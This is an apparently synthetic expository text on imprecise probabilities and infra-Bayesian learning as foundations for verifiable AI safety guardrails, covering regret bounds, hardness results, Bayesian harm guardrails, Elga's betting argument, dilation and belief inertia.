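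Kosoy's 2024 theorem gives a learner whose regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. It requires each hypothesis to restrict only the expected outcome, using linear equations whose coefficients depend linearly on a finite list of unknown parameters. The regret bound doesn't depend on the number of options, which can be infinite, but it grows with the square of the number of parameters.

The theorem covers a general version of the bit sequence, in which each outcome is a short sequence and a hypothesis fixes the probabilities of some elements given the earlier ones. In Kosoy's medical example, a doctor chooses doses every month for a patient with three possible symptoms. The probability of symptom A depends on the doses and one unknown number for the patient. The probability of symptom C depends on the doses, which other symptoms are present, and four more unknown numbers. Nobody can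 predict symptom B, so the hypothesis doesn't specify its probability. The learner can still approach the best guarantee without knowing these five numbers in advance.

Kosoy's restriction to equations is important. One of the thesis's lower bounds covers problems whose hypotheses come close to inequalities, each confining the expected outcome to one side of a plane through a d-dimensional ball. For some of these problems, any learner's regret grows at least like T to the power (d − 3)/(d − 1). The exponent is 0.5 in five dimensions and 0.9 in 21, so in high dimensions the learner barely improves. Many statements a safety engineer would want to make are inequalities, such as that a valve fails at most once in a thousand uses. With only a few options, standard methods for adversarial bandits still work whatever shape the credal sets have, but the difficulty arises when the learner must generalise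 across a very large number of options.

Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to much more general observations. An option can be a complete policy for a many-step episode, and the outcome can be the full record of that episode, so the framework includes reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, fixed probabilities describe a household robot's own movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well, but the people around it require a set of distributions because they may react to the robot in unforeseen ways.

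They call a class learnable if some learner's regret grows no faster than T raised to some exponent below 1. They test this with a quantity called the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Suppose the learner is deciding how to act and has an estimate of how its environment behaves. Some hypotheses will match that estimate to within a tolerance ε on the options the learner is likely to choose. The coefficient measures how far the learner's expected reward could fall short of what those hypotheses guarantee, if it chooses as well as possible but has the least helpful estimate. The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the learner can form sufficiently accurate estimates. It is not learnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε.

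When hypotheses are credal sets, "nearly indistinguishable" is an asymmetric relation. If every even bit so far has been 1, the observations fit both the hypothesis that even bits are always 1 and the hypothesis that even bits can be anything. No data can refute the second hypothesis in favour of the first. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure how far the estimate is from lying inside a hypothesis's credal set, and ignore how much larger the set is.

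Their method of forming estimates resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market's odds are the learner's estimate. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. The bettor for a true hypothesis would profit whenever the odds were far outside its credal set, but no bettor can end up with more than all of the wealth, so the total error stays small. With a million hypotheses, the error over any number of rounds is at most about 19 with 99% probability, in the units of the theorem. Another bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards, is needed because an estimate can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. For example, if an option is guaranteed to give a reward of at least 0.7 and actually gives 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis.

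For robust bandits with linear structure, Appel and Kosoy's bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters instead of its square. They also obtained a bound for reinforcement learning in a small world whose states someone can list in a table. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, regret over T episodes is at most of order

H × √(S³ × A × T)

up to logarithms, where the best guaranteed total reward per episode is at most 1. The best earlier bound grew like T to the power 2/3. Even so, with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the formula needs about 160 million episodes to bring the average shortfall down to 0.1, if one ignores constants and logarithms. With 1,000 states it needs a million times as many. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, so the theorem establishes that the data are sufficient without providing a practical way to use them.

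### A learner that runs in polynomial time

Kosoy and Pathak's paper of October 2026 gives the first efficient algorithm for a broad class of these linear problems. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of rounds, and regret is of order √T up to logarithms. The options and the outcomes must each form a ball, and the reward must be linear. Each hypothesis allows the expected outcomes y that satisfy

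Cy + Bx + d = 0

where x is the option and the learner does not know the matrices B and C or the vector d.

The vector w = (1, x, y) consists of the number 1, the coordinates x of the option and the coordinates y of the outcome. The equation is linear in w, so its solutions form a flat subspace. The learner has to learn enough about this subspace, but not necessarily all of it. If the adversary never uses some of the outcomes that the hypothesis allows, the learner loses nothing by not knowing about them.

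If the learner could see expected outcomes directly, each one could add a new direction to its picture of the subspace. But it sees only random outcomes, so it keeps an ellipsoid instead, consisting of every w with wᵀQ⁻¹w ≤ 1 for some matrix Q. The ellipsoid starts small and grows in the directions that the data support. A simple version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds:

1. For each option, the learner treats an expected outcome as possible if the corresponding w lies in the ellipsoid.
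2. If some option has no possible outcome, the learner plays it. Otherwise, it plays the option whose worst possible outcome gives the highest reward.
3. After n rounds with the same option, it averages the outcomes. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid in that direction by adding w̄w̄ᵀ to Q, where w̄ is the w for that average.

If the average lies inside the ellipsoid, the block adds little regret, because the learner received at least its worst-case estimate of the reward, and that estimate was at most about 1/√n below V*. If the average lies outside, the block may add a lot of regret, but each enlargement more than doubles the determinant of Q, which can happen only about log n times for a fixed number of dimensions. Total regret is therefore of order n log n + T/√n, and choosing n near T^(2/3) gives regret of order T^(2/3).

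The faster version doesn't wait for a bad block to finish. It replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a penalty and plays the option x that maximises

min [r(x, y) + √T × wᵀQ⁻¹w], over all outcomes y in the ball

After each round, the learner averages the outcomes of the current block and uses the average to compute wᵀQ⁻¹w. When this value times the number of rounds in the block reaches 1, the learner ends the block and updates Q, giving longer blocks more weight. A block can end after a few rounds if the outcomes are very surprising, or last much longer if the option behaves as expected. There are about log T blocks, and the total regret falls to order √T. No learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and require it. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved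 it to √T.

The learner still has to find the best option at the start of each block, which means choosing the option that maximises a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality, a standard technique, to rewrite the inner minimum as a maximum. The result is a single maximisation with only six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the problem has. The shape of the sets keeps this number fixed, because a single quadratic inequality describes a ball in any number of dimensions. An algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems in polynomial time.

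The bound gets worse if the solutions of the equation barely touch the ball of outcomes. In two dimensions, a line at height 1 touches a circle of radius 1 at a single point. If the line moves down by 0.0001, the part inside the circle is 0.028 long. A tiny error about the hypothesis can then produce a much larger error about the worst outcome, so Kosoy and Pathak require the solutions to meet the ball's surface at no less than a minimum angle.

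Although infra-Bayesian decisions are pessimistic within a hypothesis, this learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It starts with a small set of possible outcomes, so it favors options whose bad outcomes it has not yet seen. This optimism makes learning fast because the learner either gets a good result or gains information from a bad one. A gatekeeper should do the opposite and block an action until there is evidence that its bad outcomes are rare.

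The constants are also too large for a practical certificate. With five dimensions each for options and outcomes, rewards between −1 and 1, and the most favourable angle, the paper's explicit bound exceeds the largest possible loss until roughly ten trillion rounds have passed. The algorithm would probably do much better in practice, since bounds proved this way are rarely tight, but a verifier could rely only on proved bounds.

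### How small changes make the problem intractable

Kosoy and Pathak also show that several modest extensions of their setting are NP-hard. An efficient method for any of them would give efficient methods for a huge family of problems, including many scheduling and routing problems, and most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. These results do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption that an OpenAI system refuted in October 2026.

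| Options | Outcomes | Equations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Efficient learner, regret of order √T |
| Simplex | Ball | Linear | Efficient learner, regret of order √T |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Polytope | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | NP-hard |

A simplex is the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. The probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex with one corner for each outcome, so the third row covers one of the most familiar ways to describe chance. To prove that this case is hard, Kosoy and Pathak start with the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. They turn any network into a hypothesis whose best guaranteed value is proportional to the square root of that maximum number of links. Anyone who could find a nearly optimal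 option could therefore solve the network problem.

This makes planning hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Learning can't be easier, because a fast learner could be used to build a fast planner. The planner would simulate the known hypothesis, let the learner play against the simulation, and copy the learner's choice from a random round. If the learner's regret is low enough, that choice will probably be close to the best.

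When the options form a simplex, they cause no trouble, because the learner only has to consider the corners, and a simplex has just one more corner than it has dimensions. A general polytope, which is a shape with flat faces, can have far more corners. A cube in 50 dimensions has 100 faces but about a quadrillion corners, and Kosoy and Pathak's construction hides the answer to the network problem at one of them.

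In the last row, the option can change how outcomes relate to each other. Suppose the expected number of injuries a car causes equals an unknown rate, times its speed, times the expected number of pedestrians. The speed is the option, and the injuries and pedestrians are outcomes, so the equation multiplies an option, an unknown and an outcome. In the efficient case, options and outcomes appear only in separate terms. This restriction is severe for a world model, since the effect of an action usually depends on what else is happening.

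Learning can be computationally hard even when planning is easy, as Kosoy and Pathak show with another example. Each hypothesis corresponds to a secret group of k points out of n, and the best option is to name that group, so planning is trivial for anyone who knows the hypothesis. The adversary can show the learner the same network in every round. If the network contains a group of k points that are all linked to each other, the observations fit the hypothesis for that group, under which the best option guarantees a reward of 1. A learner that names any group with a missing link loses at least 2/(k(k − 1)) in that round. To keep its regret low, it has to find a fully linked group, which is another NP-hard problem. The network is visible from the first round, so the difficulty is computational and doesn't come from a lack of data.

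### From a learning theorem to a verifier

The hardness of planning is less of a problem for guaranteed safe AI than it may appear. In Kosoy and Pathak's constructions, finding the best option is hard, but computing the guaranteed value of a given option is easy, and in the network example a short formula gives it. ARIA's approach divides the work in the same way, with a powerful AI system proposing a policy and a simple program checking the proof. The verifier may therefore be able to check a good policy even if NP-hardness prevents the AI system from finding the best one. However, the verifier needs a hypothesis to check against, and the last example shows that identifying a useful one from experience can also be hard.

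Regret bounds also assume that at least one hypothesis in the class is true, and aren't guaranteed to hold if none is. They require the learner to get repeated chances. A robust bandit offers the same options in every round, and in the reinforcement learning results each episode starts afresh. But after a power grid collapses or a patient dies, the next round doesn't begin from the same state.

The work closest to the world models that ARIA has in mind replaces the transition probabilities of a decision process with credal sets. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how such a process can replace a more detailed one by merging many states into a few. For example, a warehouse robot's exact position might be reduced to the room it is in. The robot's chance of reaching the door in the next minute might be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, depending on where it is in the room, and the simplified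 model allows that whole range. If the ranges cover the detailed behaviour, a guarantee in the simplified model also holds in the detailed one, as with the sound abstractions of the previous section. An algorithm also exists for finding the best policy in such a process over a limited number of steps.

This method still works with a list of states, which grows quickly. A system with 100 components that can each be in 10 conditions has 10¹⁰⁰ states, far too many to list, though engineers can describe it compactly through the components and their connections. Learning theorems for robust bandits don't yet use that kind of structure. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak listed as open questions which other classes of hypotheses have efficient learners and whether their techniques could produce such learners for the setting of Appel and Kosoy, which includes even small tables of states. No theorem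 in this line of work yet covers a large world model built from many interacting parts.

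## The case for keeping a single probability distribution

A Bayesian can accept that nobody knows which model of the world is right and still see no need for credal sets. A single probability distribution can spread its weight over many rival theories, and designers can add caution later, when they decide how to use the distribution. This approach keeps the ordinary rules for learning from evidence and has its own safety theorems.

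### A cautious theory from a single posterior

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a guardrail that does the same job as the gatekeeper in the earlier example: it blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. The guardrail works with a countable list of theories. Each theory τ is a complete probabilistic model of the observations, and also gives every proposed action a probability of harm. Once the data D have arrived, Bayes' rule turns a theory's prior weight into its posterior weight:

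P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to the members of a committee, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee goes by its average opinion, the majority can drown out a member who correctly foresees harm. If it goes by its most alarmed member, it never underestimates the risk, but one eccentric can block everything. The compromise is to weigh alarm by plausibility. The guardrail looks for the cautious theory

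τ̃ = the theory τ that maximises P(τ | D) × P(harm | action, τ)

and then uses the harm probability that τ̃ gives, without multiplying it by the weight.

For the gatekeeper with 99% of its weight on M1 and 1% on M2, the products of weight and risk are 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099 for M1 and 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 for M2. Because M2's product is larger, the guardrail uses M2's risk of 0.02 and blocks an action that would have passed under the weighted average. The guardrail would use M1's risk instead only if M2's weight fell below about 0.5%.

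The first theorem covers independent observations from a fixed source, which statisticians call the i.i.d. case. It assumes that the true theory τ* is on the list with a positive prior weight, and that no two theories on the list are the same distribution. Then, with probability 1, there comes a point after which

P(harm | action, τ*) ≤ P(harm | action, τ̃)

for every action. The data eventually give the truth more weight than any rival, and from then on a rival can have a larger product only by giving a higher probability of harm.

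The designers can't tell from the theorem when they have reached that point. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth by its relative entropy from the rival theory, which is tiny if the two differ only about rare events. If the true probability of an accident is two in a million and the rival theory's is one in a million, shifting the odds by a factor of ten takes about six million observations.

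### When the source of the data can change

An AI system's actions change what it observes, so its data are rarely independent draws. The second theorem does not assume independence, and its guarantee holds from the first observation. The guarantee relies on the fact that, for any δ between 0 and 1, a Bayesian learner's posterior weight on the true theory has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior weight. This is because, when the true theory generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior weight is never expected to rise with the next observation. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value.

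The guardrail uses this fact to decide which theories to take seriously:

1. It ranks the theories by posterior weight.
2. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It estimates the risk of an action by the highest harm probability among the theories it has kept.

If α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always in the set and the guardrail never underestimates the risk of any action.

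Suppose the prior weight of M2 is again 1% and the designers accept δ = 5%. They set α just below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. If they try the action under supervision and no harm occurs, M2 drops out after about 150 trials. If M2 is true, the probability of 150 harmless trials in a row is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 4.8%, so the theorem's 5% bound is nearly tight.

The argument depends on the prior giving the true theory positive weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a fair coin produces the data but the prior covers only two theories, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. The odds between them depend on the surplus of heads over tails, which fluctuates without bound, so the posterior never settles. If the theories put the probability of heads at 0.6 and 0.4, a surplus of 12 heads gives odds of about 130 to 1 for the first, and a later surplus of 12 tails gives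 the same odds for the second. If heads meant harm and α were 0.01, the guardrail would sometimes keep only the second theory and estimate the risk of harm at 0.4 when it was really 0.5.

A positive weight can also be too small to help. In many Bayesian proposals, a theory's prior weight halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. A true theory 100 bits long would then have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and α would have to be even smaller. At such a threshold, the guardrail keeps almost every theory except those the data have nearly refuted.

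A low threshold does have one advantage. One theory might describe when harm occurs, and another when the sensors record it. Both predict the same data while the sensors work, so the evidence can't favour the first. With a small enough α, the guardrail very probably keeps both until the sensors fail. If the first theory treats tampering with the sensors as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with them.

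Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated bandit problem with ten options. Ten hidden binary numbers determined the average reward of each option, and the agent began with equal weight on all 1,024 possibilities. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so seeking reward pushed the agent towards harm. Over 10,000 episodes of up to 25 choices, the guardrail from the second theorem blocked almost everything when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions but little reward. At intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average. At high values, it usually underestimated the risk of options whose true probability of harm was 0.5.

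For δ = 5%, the theorem requires α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Values of α this small, which give a meaningful guarantee, may therefore be too cautious to be useful, even in a problem where the list certainly includes the truth and a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

### From a cautious theory to an honest predictor

Bengio's group has since built a larger proposal around a single posterior. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Its posterior would favour simple theories that fit the data, while retaining competing explanations to avoid overconfidence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) analyses the system's central part, a neural network trained to approximate the posterior probability of statements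 in ordinary language.

The new guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold, compared with giving no answer. It calculates the probability of harm from the whole posterior, so a theory with a weight of 1% contributes only 1% to the estimate. The rule does not use the cautious theory of 2024, although the designers can set a low threshold to allow for error.

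The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides risks. It states that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and C limits how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny, because a major harm would require many coordinated false reassurances. In their illustration, a chatbot's guardrail has to make 10,000 particular mistakes, each with a probability of 1%. If the mistakes were independent, the combined probability would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, however, and nobody can yet calculate C or R for a real system.

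The theorem also measures danger by the posterior rather than by the truth. If the posterior misses a hazard, a predictor that copies it perfectly still counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues therefore still need a correct model in their class. They argue that the class contains one because a model can be any computer program, which covers every known scientific theory. This makes realizability more plausible than it would be for a short list of models, but the correct program may still have only a tiny weight. They also note that many individually acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, and they leave empirical tests to future work.

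### Elga's two bets

Many people betting on Ellsberg's urns don't choose as if they had a single probability distribution, but that doesn't show they are right to choose this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative explanation by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, in which people apply habits suited to bets that someone may have rigged. A model with precise probabilities can produce the same choices.

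Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) argues that a perfectly rational agent must have precise probabilities. He starts with a case that seems to favour sets of probabilities. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste is hard to defend, so one might say only that it lies between 10% and 80%. Elga objects that there is no acceptable rule for making choices with such an interval.

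Let H be a proposition whose probability could be anywhere in that interval. An agent that cares only about money receives two offers, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows about both offers in advance and learns nothing about H between them.

| Choice | H true | H false | Worst expected value |
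|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A only | −$10 | $15 | −$5 |
| B only | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 |

An agent with a single distribution accepts A if P(H) is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4, so it always accepts at least one. An agent that applies the maximin rule to each bet separately refuses both and gives up a certain $5. Elga considers this plainly irrational. Isaac Levi accepted the corresponding result for his own theory, arguing that an agent need not use the same distribution for two separate decisions.

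Elga also rejects several repairs. One would narrow the interval to between 60% and 80% after the agent refuses A, so that it then accepts B. But refusing a bet on rain is not evidence about the weather. Another would require the agent to accept B if it has refused A, but allow it to refuse B if A was never offered. Elga objects that refusing A doesn't change the agent's finances, so the agent faces the same choice about B in both cases.

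A better reply is to apply the maximin rule to the whole plan. Taking both bets has the highest worst case in the table, and the agent doesn't have to bind itself to that plan. Once it holds A, adding B raises its worst case from −$5 to $5, so it will take B. If it had refused A, it would refuse B too, as it would if B were the only offer. Because it can foresee both choices, it accepts A. Michael St Jules pointed out that reasoning backwards from the second choice solves the problem without commitment, in the discussion below Grilo's forum post *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2026). Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, likewise argue that agents with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the maximin rule itself.

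This seems to answer the case that Elga describes, but at a price. With a single distribution, the expected value of two bets is the sum of their separate expected values, so an agent that cares only about money can judge each bet without thinking about the other. Lower expectations satisfy only

L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g)

which here means that 5 is at least −12.50. Under the maximin rule, the value of a bet depends on everything else the agent holds and expects to be offered. If B comes as a surprise after the agent has refused A, the $5 is lost.

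For guaranteed safe AI, this is a reason to verify complete policies, as Dalrymple and colleagues propose. A gatekeeper that checks one action at a time could block two actions that are risky separately but safe together. But checking combinations takes a lot of computation, since 30 yes-or-no decisions have more than a billion combinations. And if evidence arrives between the choices, the agent may no longer want to follow the plan that looked best at the start.

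### Probabilities over the members of a set

A hierarchical model starts from the same distributions as a credal set, but puts a second probability distribution μ over them. The probability of an event A is then the average

q(A) = Eμ[p(A)]

For a single decision, only q matters, which is why the gatekeeper that averaged M1 and M2 behaved as if it had one model. However, μ also determines how q changes with new evidence. Suppose two people both give heads a probability of 0.5, one because she is certain that the coin is fair and the other because he considers every bias equally likely. After ten heads in a row, her probability is still 0.5, while his is 11/12. A single distribution can therefore distinguish a well-supported 50% from a guess, which answers the complaint that a precise probability has to hide how little someone knows.

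Defenders of sets reply that someone still has to choose μ. A uniform choice depends on how the modeller describes the unknown, as with the pump's hours and failure rates. For Elga's proposition H, treating all probabilities from 0.1 to 0.8 as equally likely gives an average probability of 0.45, and the agent accepts both bets. Treating all odds from 1/9 to 4 as equally likely gives an average probability of about 0.61, and the agent refuses A. A third distribution, over the possible choices of μ, would also have to be chosen.

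Bayesians often respond that enough data will make the choice of μ unimportant, but this is less reliable for rare harms. Suppose an action causes no harm in 600 trials. A uniform prior over its harm probability gives an estimate of 1/602, or about 0.0017. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.5/601, or about 0.0008. If the limit is 0.001, a gatekeeper using the uniform prior blocks the action and one using the Jeffreys prior allows it. Further harmless trials lower both estimates, but the uniform prior's estimate stays about twice as high.

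Sets don't remove the arbitrary choice either, because someone has to pick the limits 0.1 and 0.8. Under the maximin rule, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is then worth exactly $10, which is as precise as the $45 given by the average, 0.45. The advantage of the set is that people who disagree about μ can accept the same interval, and a safety bound that holds throughout the interval holds for all of them.

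The deeper disagreement is over whether an ideal reasoner would always have precise probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of precise probabilities think people lack them only because they have limited computing power and limited insight into their own beliefs. Defenders of credal sets think that even a reasoner without those limits might lack the evidence to single out one distribution. The second view seems more relevant to a safety guarantee, since a faster computer would not supply missing data about disasters.

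### Where the two positions meet

The guardrail in the second theorem of 2024 evaluates an action by its worst case among the theories it retains. Adding every mixture of those theories would produce a credal set without changing any worst case. The guardrail therefore applies the same test as ARIA's verifier, but to a set selected using the posterior. In 1982 Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a similar rule, which applies maximin only to distributions that are reliable enough. Elga rejects their rule, among others, and his objection to judging bets one at a time applies equally to the guardrail.

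*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already combined Bayesian learning with worst-case choice. Its idealised agent maximises its worst expected reward over a set of world models, and a pessimism parameter controls the size of the set. Given an assumption about the class of models, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability at least 1 − δ, never cause an unprecedented event. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent sometimes hands control to a mentor. The probability that it does so falls to zero over time, and the value of its policy comes to at least match the mentor's. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to remedy their own guardrail's excessive caution.

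The two approaches still differ in how much each member of the set has to describe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis about the bit sequence from the previous section can leave the even bits open, but a Bayesian theory is true only if it gives the right probabilities for them. If the rule behind them takes 1,000 bits to write down, a prior that halves a theory's weight for every bit gives the true theory a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. To keep a theory with so little weight, the guardrail would also have to keep a vast number of others that fit the past but disagree about the future. One open problem that Bengio and colleagues list is to find bounds that need only partial explanations. Solving it would bring their approach closer to infra-Bayesianism, which also has a prior, but over incomplete hypotheses.

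The Bayesian set also lacks the one-way protection of a fixed credal set. Suppose M1 has 99% of the posterior weight, M2 has 1%, and α is 0.008. M2 stays in the set, and the guardrail blocks the action. If someone adds harmless-looking theories that take half of the total weight, M2's weight falls to 0.5%, it drops out of the set, and the guardrail allows the action. Auditors would therefore have to check every added theory and its weight, as they would with a weighted average.

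## What happens to a set of distributions when evidence arrives

A verifier that stays in use after deployment has to revise its world model as observations arrive. With a single distribution it can use Bayes' rule. The standard rule for a credal set K, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, applies Bayes' rule to every member separately. After an event E, the new set is

K given E = all p(· | E), for p in K with p(E) > 0

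A member drops out only if it gave E zero probability. The others stay, however badly they predicted E. If each member were a different person's opinion, each person would be reasoning correctly. Problems appear when someone has to make a decision using the whole set.

### Dilation

Let X be the event that a fair coin lands heads. A second coin lands heads with probability θ, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and the two tosses are independent. Someone looks at both coins and reports only whether they match. For each θ, Bayes' rule gives

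P(X | match) = ½θ / [½θ + ½(1 − θ)] = θ

P(X | no match) = 1 − θ

Before the report, every distribution in the set gives X a probability of exactly 1/2. Afterwards, their probabilities for X cover the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever report arrives. Statisticians call this widening "dilation".

Under the maximin rule, dilation can make free information harmful. Suppose a ticket costs $40 and pays $100 if X is true. Before the report, buying it has an expected gain of $10 under every distribution in the set. After either report, the worst distribution in the set gives an expected loss of $40, so the agent refuses. An agent that foresaw this would pay up to $10 to avoid hearing the report before it decides. This can't happen with a single distribution, because free evidence then never lowers the expected value of the agent's choices, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967.

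An untested sensor could put a gatekeeper in the same position. Suppose every member of its set gives an action a harm probability of 0.0005, within the limit of 0.001. The sensor predicts whether the action will cause harm, and is right with some probability between 0.3 and 0.9. If the sensor predicts harm, the upper probability of harm rises to about 0.0045. If it predicts no harm, the upper probability still rises to about 0.0012, because the sensor might be wrong more often than right. The gatekeeper would allow the action without the sensor, but blocks it after either reading.

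The philosopher Roger White argues that dilation is a sign of irrational belief. He reasons that if someone knows their probability for X will be the whole interval tomorrow whatever happens, it should be the whole interval today. Defenders of credal sets answer that the interval only summarises the set. Each distribution in the set still obeys White's principle, since its probabilities for X after the two possible reports, θ and 1 − θ, average to its original 1/2. The sets after the two reports also differ, although they give X the same interval. After a match, learning that the second coin landed heads would make X certain, and after a mismatch it would make X impossible. This is a good defence of the set as a description of belief, but it doesn't help a gatekeeper that compares only the upper end of the interval with a limit.

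### Inertia

In *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013), Rinard describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one tenth are. If a member of the set starts with probability x that all are green, then after n green draws, replacing the marble each time, it has

P(all green | n green draws) = x / [x + (1 − x) × 0.1ⁿ]

One green draw raises a member's probability from x = 1/2 to about 0.91. But for any number n of green draws, every final value from 0 to 1 can be reached from some starting value of x. So a set that starts with every x from 0 to 1 also ends with every value from 0 to 1, an effect philosophers call belief inertia. Rinard points out that even four billion green draws in a row would leave the interval unchanged.

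The gatekeeper with models M1 and M2 has the same fault, because its set contains all mixtures of the two. Suppose its designers test the action 10,000 times under supervision and see no harm. The probability of that record is about 0.37 under M1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁸ under M2, which has a harm probability of 0.02 per trial. M2 still stays in the set, so the upper probability of harm on the next trial remains 0.02.

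Removing the most extreme starting values does not guarantee that evidence will narrow the set's range of estimates. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder considers a coin of unknown bias and the set of all distributions that meet two conditions. Each starts with an estimate of the bias strictly between two limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9, and each gives positive probability to every range of biases. Vallinder proves that after any record of flips, every value between the limits is still the estimate of some member.

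The proof uses beta distributions, which act like a memory of h imaginary heads and t imaginary tails. After k heads in n real flips, the estimate for the next flip is

(h + k) / (h + t + n)

Suppose 1,000 flips give 500 heads. A member with h = 800,300 and t = 199,700 starts with an estimate of 0.8003 and ends at 0.8. The data move every member's estimate towards 1/2, but the set always contains members with h + t so large that their estimates hardly change.

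Vallinder argues that this affects far more than coins if a set must include every distribution compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence arrives, the set contains almost all distributions, so the probability of a proposition spans the interval from 0 to 1. Knowing an objective chance would narrow the interval, but inertia prevents anyone from learning the chance from frequencies. Someone might infer it from a physical symmetry, but only if they already trust a theory about which factors matter, and their probability for that theory also starts at the whole interval. The same is true of their probability that someone is an expert they could rely on. Vallinder concludes that every proposition keeps the interval from 0 to 1 unless the evidence logically settles it.

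The philosopher James Joyce, whose view Vallinder criticises, accepts inertia for the coin. He argues that someone who knows nothing about a coin also has no settled view about what its flips would show. This may be a reasonable account of ignorance, but a verifier that started with such ignorance could never approve anything based on tests.

### Repairs and their price

One fix is to restrict the starting set. If the gatekeeper's designers exclude every mixture with more than 99% of its weight on M2, the action passes after 381 harmless trials. With a cap of 99.9%, it passes after 496. The designers have to choose the cap, and they can't learn from trials which cap is right.

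When the harm rate is unknown, the designers must limit how slowly the members can respond to evidence. Vallinder suggests using only beta distributions in which h and t stay within a fixed ratio of each other. This can't be enough, because it restricts the initial estimate but not the size of h + t, so Vallinder's theorem still applies. If h + t is instead fixed at s, the upper probability of harm after n harmless trials is s/(n + s). For s = 2, it reaches 0.001 after 1,998 trials, and for s = 20, after 19,980. Both sets can start with estimates anywhere between 0 and 1, so a wide interval for the next outcome need not prevent learning. However, choosing s is a judgement about how much data should count as a lot.

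Rinard defends restricting the set on other grounds. A person should be more confident of drawing green from an urn they know is all green than from an urn they know nothing about. So no distribution in the set should give green from the second urn a probability of 1. Comparing the second urn with one known to be all green except for one white marble in a million also rules out probabilities of 0.999999 or higher. But Rinard also thinks that no exact cut-off is correct, which makes this a better argument against the widest set than for any particular smaller one.

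Another repair drops members that predicted badly. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, examine a rule called Alpha Cut, which keeps a member p only if

p(E) ≥ α × max q(E), over all q in K

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. If the gatekeeper applies this test to the whole record with α = 0.75, it allows the action after 106 harmless trials. But if M2 is true, the probability of reaching that point without any harm is still about 12%.

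Peden and colleagues apply the rule, also with α = 0.75, to a coin whose probability of heads starts anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. After one toss lands heads, the interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.99, which already excludes a fair coin. If the interval instead starts at 0 to 1, one head narrows it to 0.75 to 1, but another 199 heads leave it there. This is because, in their version, the lower end is 0.75 times the upper end unless ordinary conditioning gives a narrower interval, which it never does from this starting set. Judging members on the whole record would avoid this problem, since a coin with a fixed 80% chance of heads has a probability of only about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ of landing heads 200 times in a row.

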